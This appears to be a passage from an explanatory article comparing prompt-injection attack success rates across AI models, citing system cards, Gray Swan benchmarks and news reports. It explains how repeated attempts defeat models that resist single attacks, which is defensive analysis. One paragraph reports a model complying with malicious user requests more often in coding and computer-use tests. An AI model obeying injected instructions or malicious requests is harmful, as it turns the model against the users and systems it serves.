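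The difference was much larger in the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reports that attacks in browser tests succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The 31.5% can't be directly compared with the 8.0% for Opus 4.5, because the test had changed. The older Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.7% in the same comparison as Opus 4.8.

These results are more encouraging than those for the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, but Anthropic chose the attacks used to test its own safeguards. It can also design those safeguards around its own browser product. A customer who puts a free classifier in front of an API shouldn't expect the same reduction.

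Repeated attempts can defeat even a model that resists most single attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan had succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, the formula from the BIPIA section would give 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The lower measured rate at 100 suggests that attacks nearly always fail on some targets and succeed within a few attempts on others, so the 4.7% average understates the risk for the weaker targets.

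Later models have improved further. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A true rate of around 2% could still produce zero successes in 129 scenarios, and a test in which no attacks succeed can't measure how much another safeguard would help.

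Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But in tests of coding and computer use without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A model that resists instructions hidden in a web page can evidently still comply with a malicious user.

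OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* puts the success rate of direct attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol at about 0.05%. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, the average success rate was 3.77%. The second figure is more relevant to applications that read email or web pages, although it measures attempts in a test environment, not the chance of a breach in use.

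The choice of model can make more difference than a prompt defence. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives results from Gray Swan's tracker for indirect injection with 15 different attacks. The attack success rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model. Neither spotlighting nor sandwiching made nearly as much difference in the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues.
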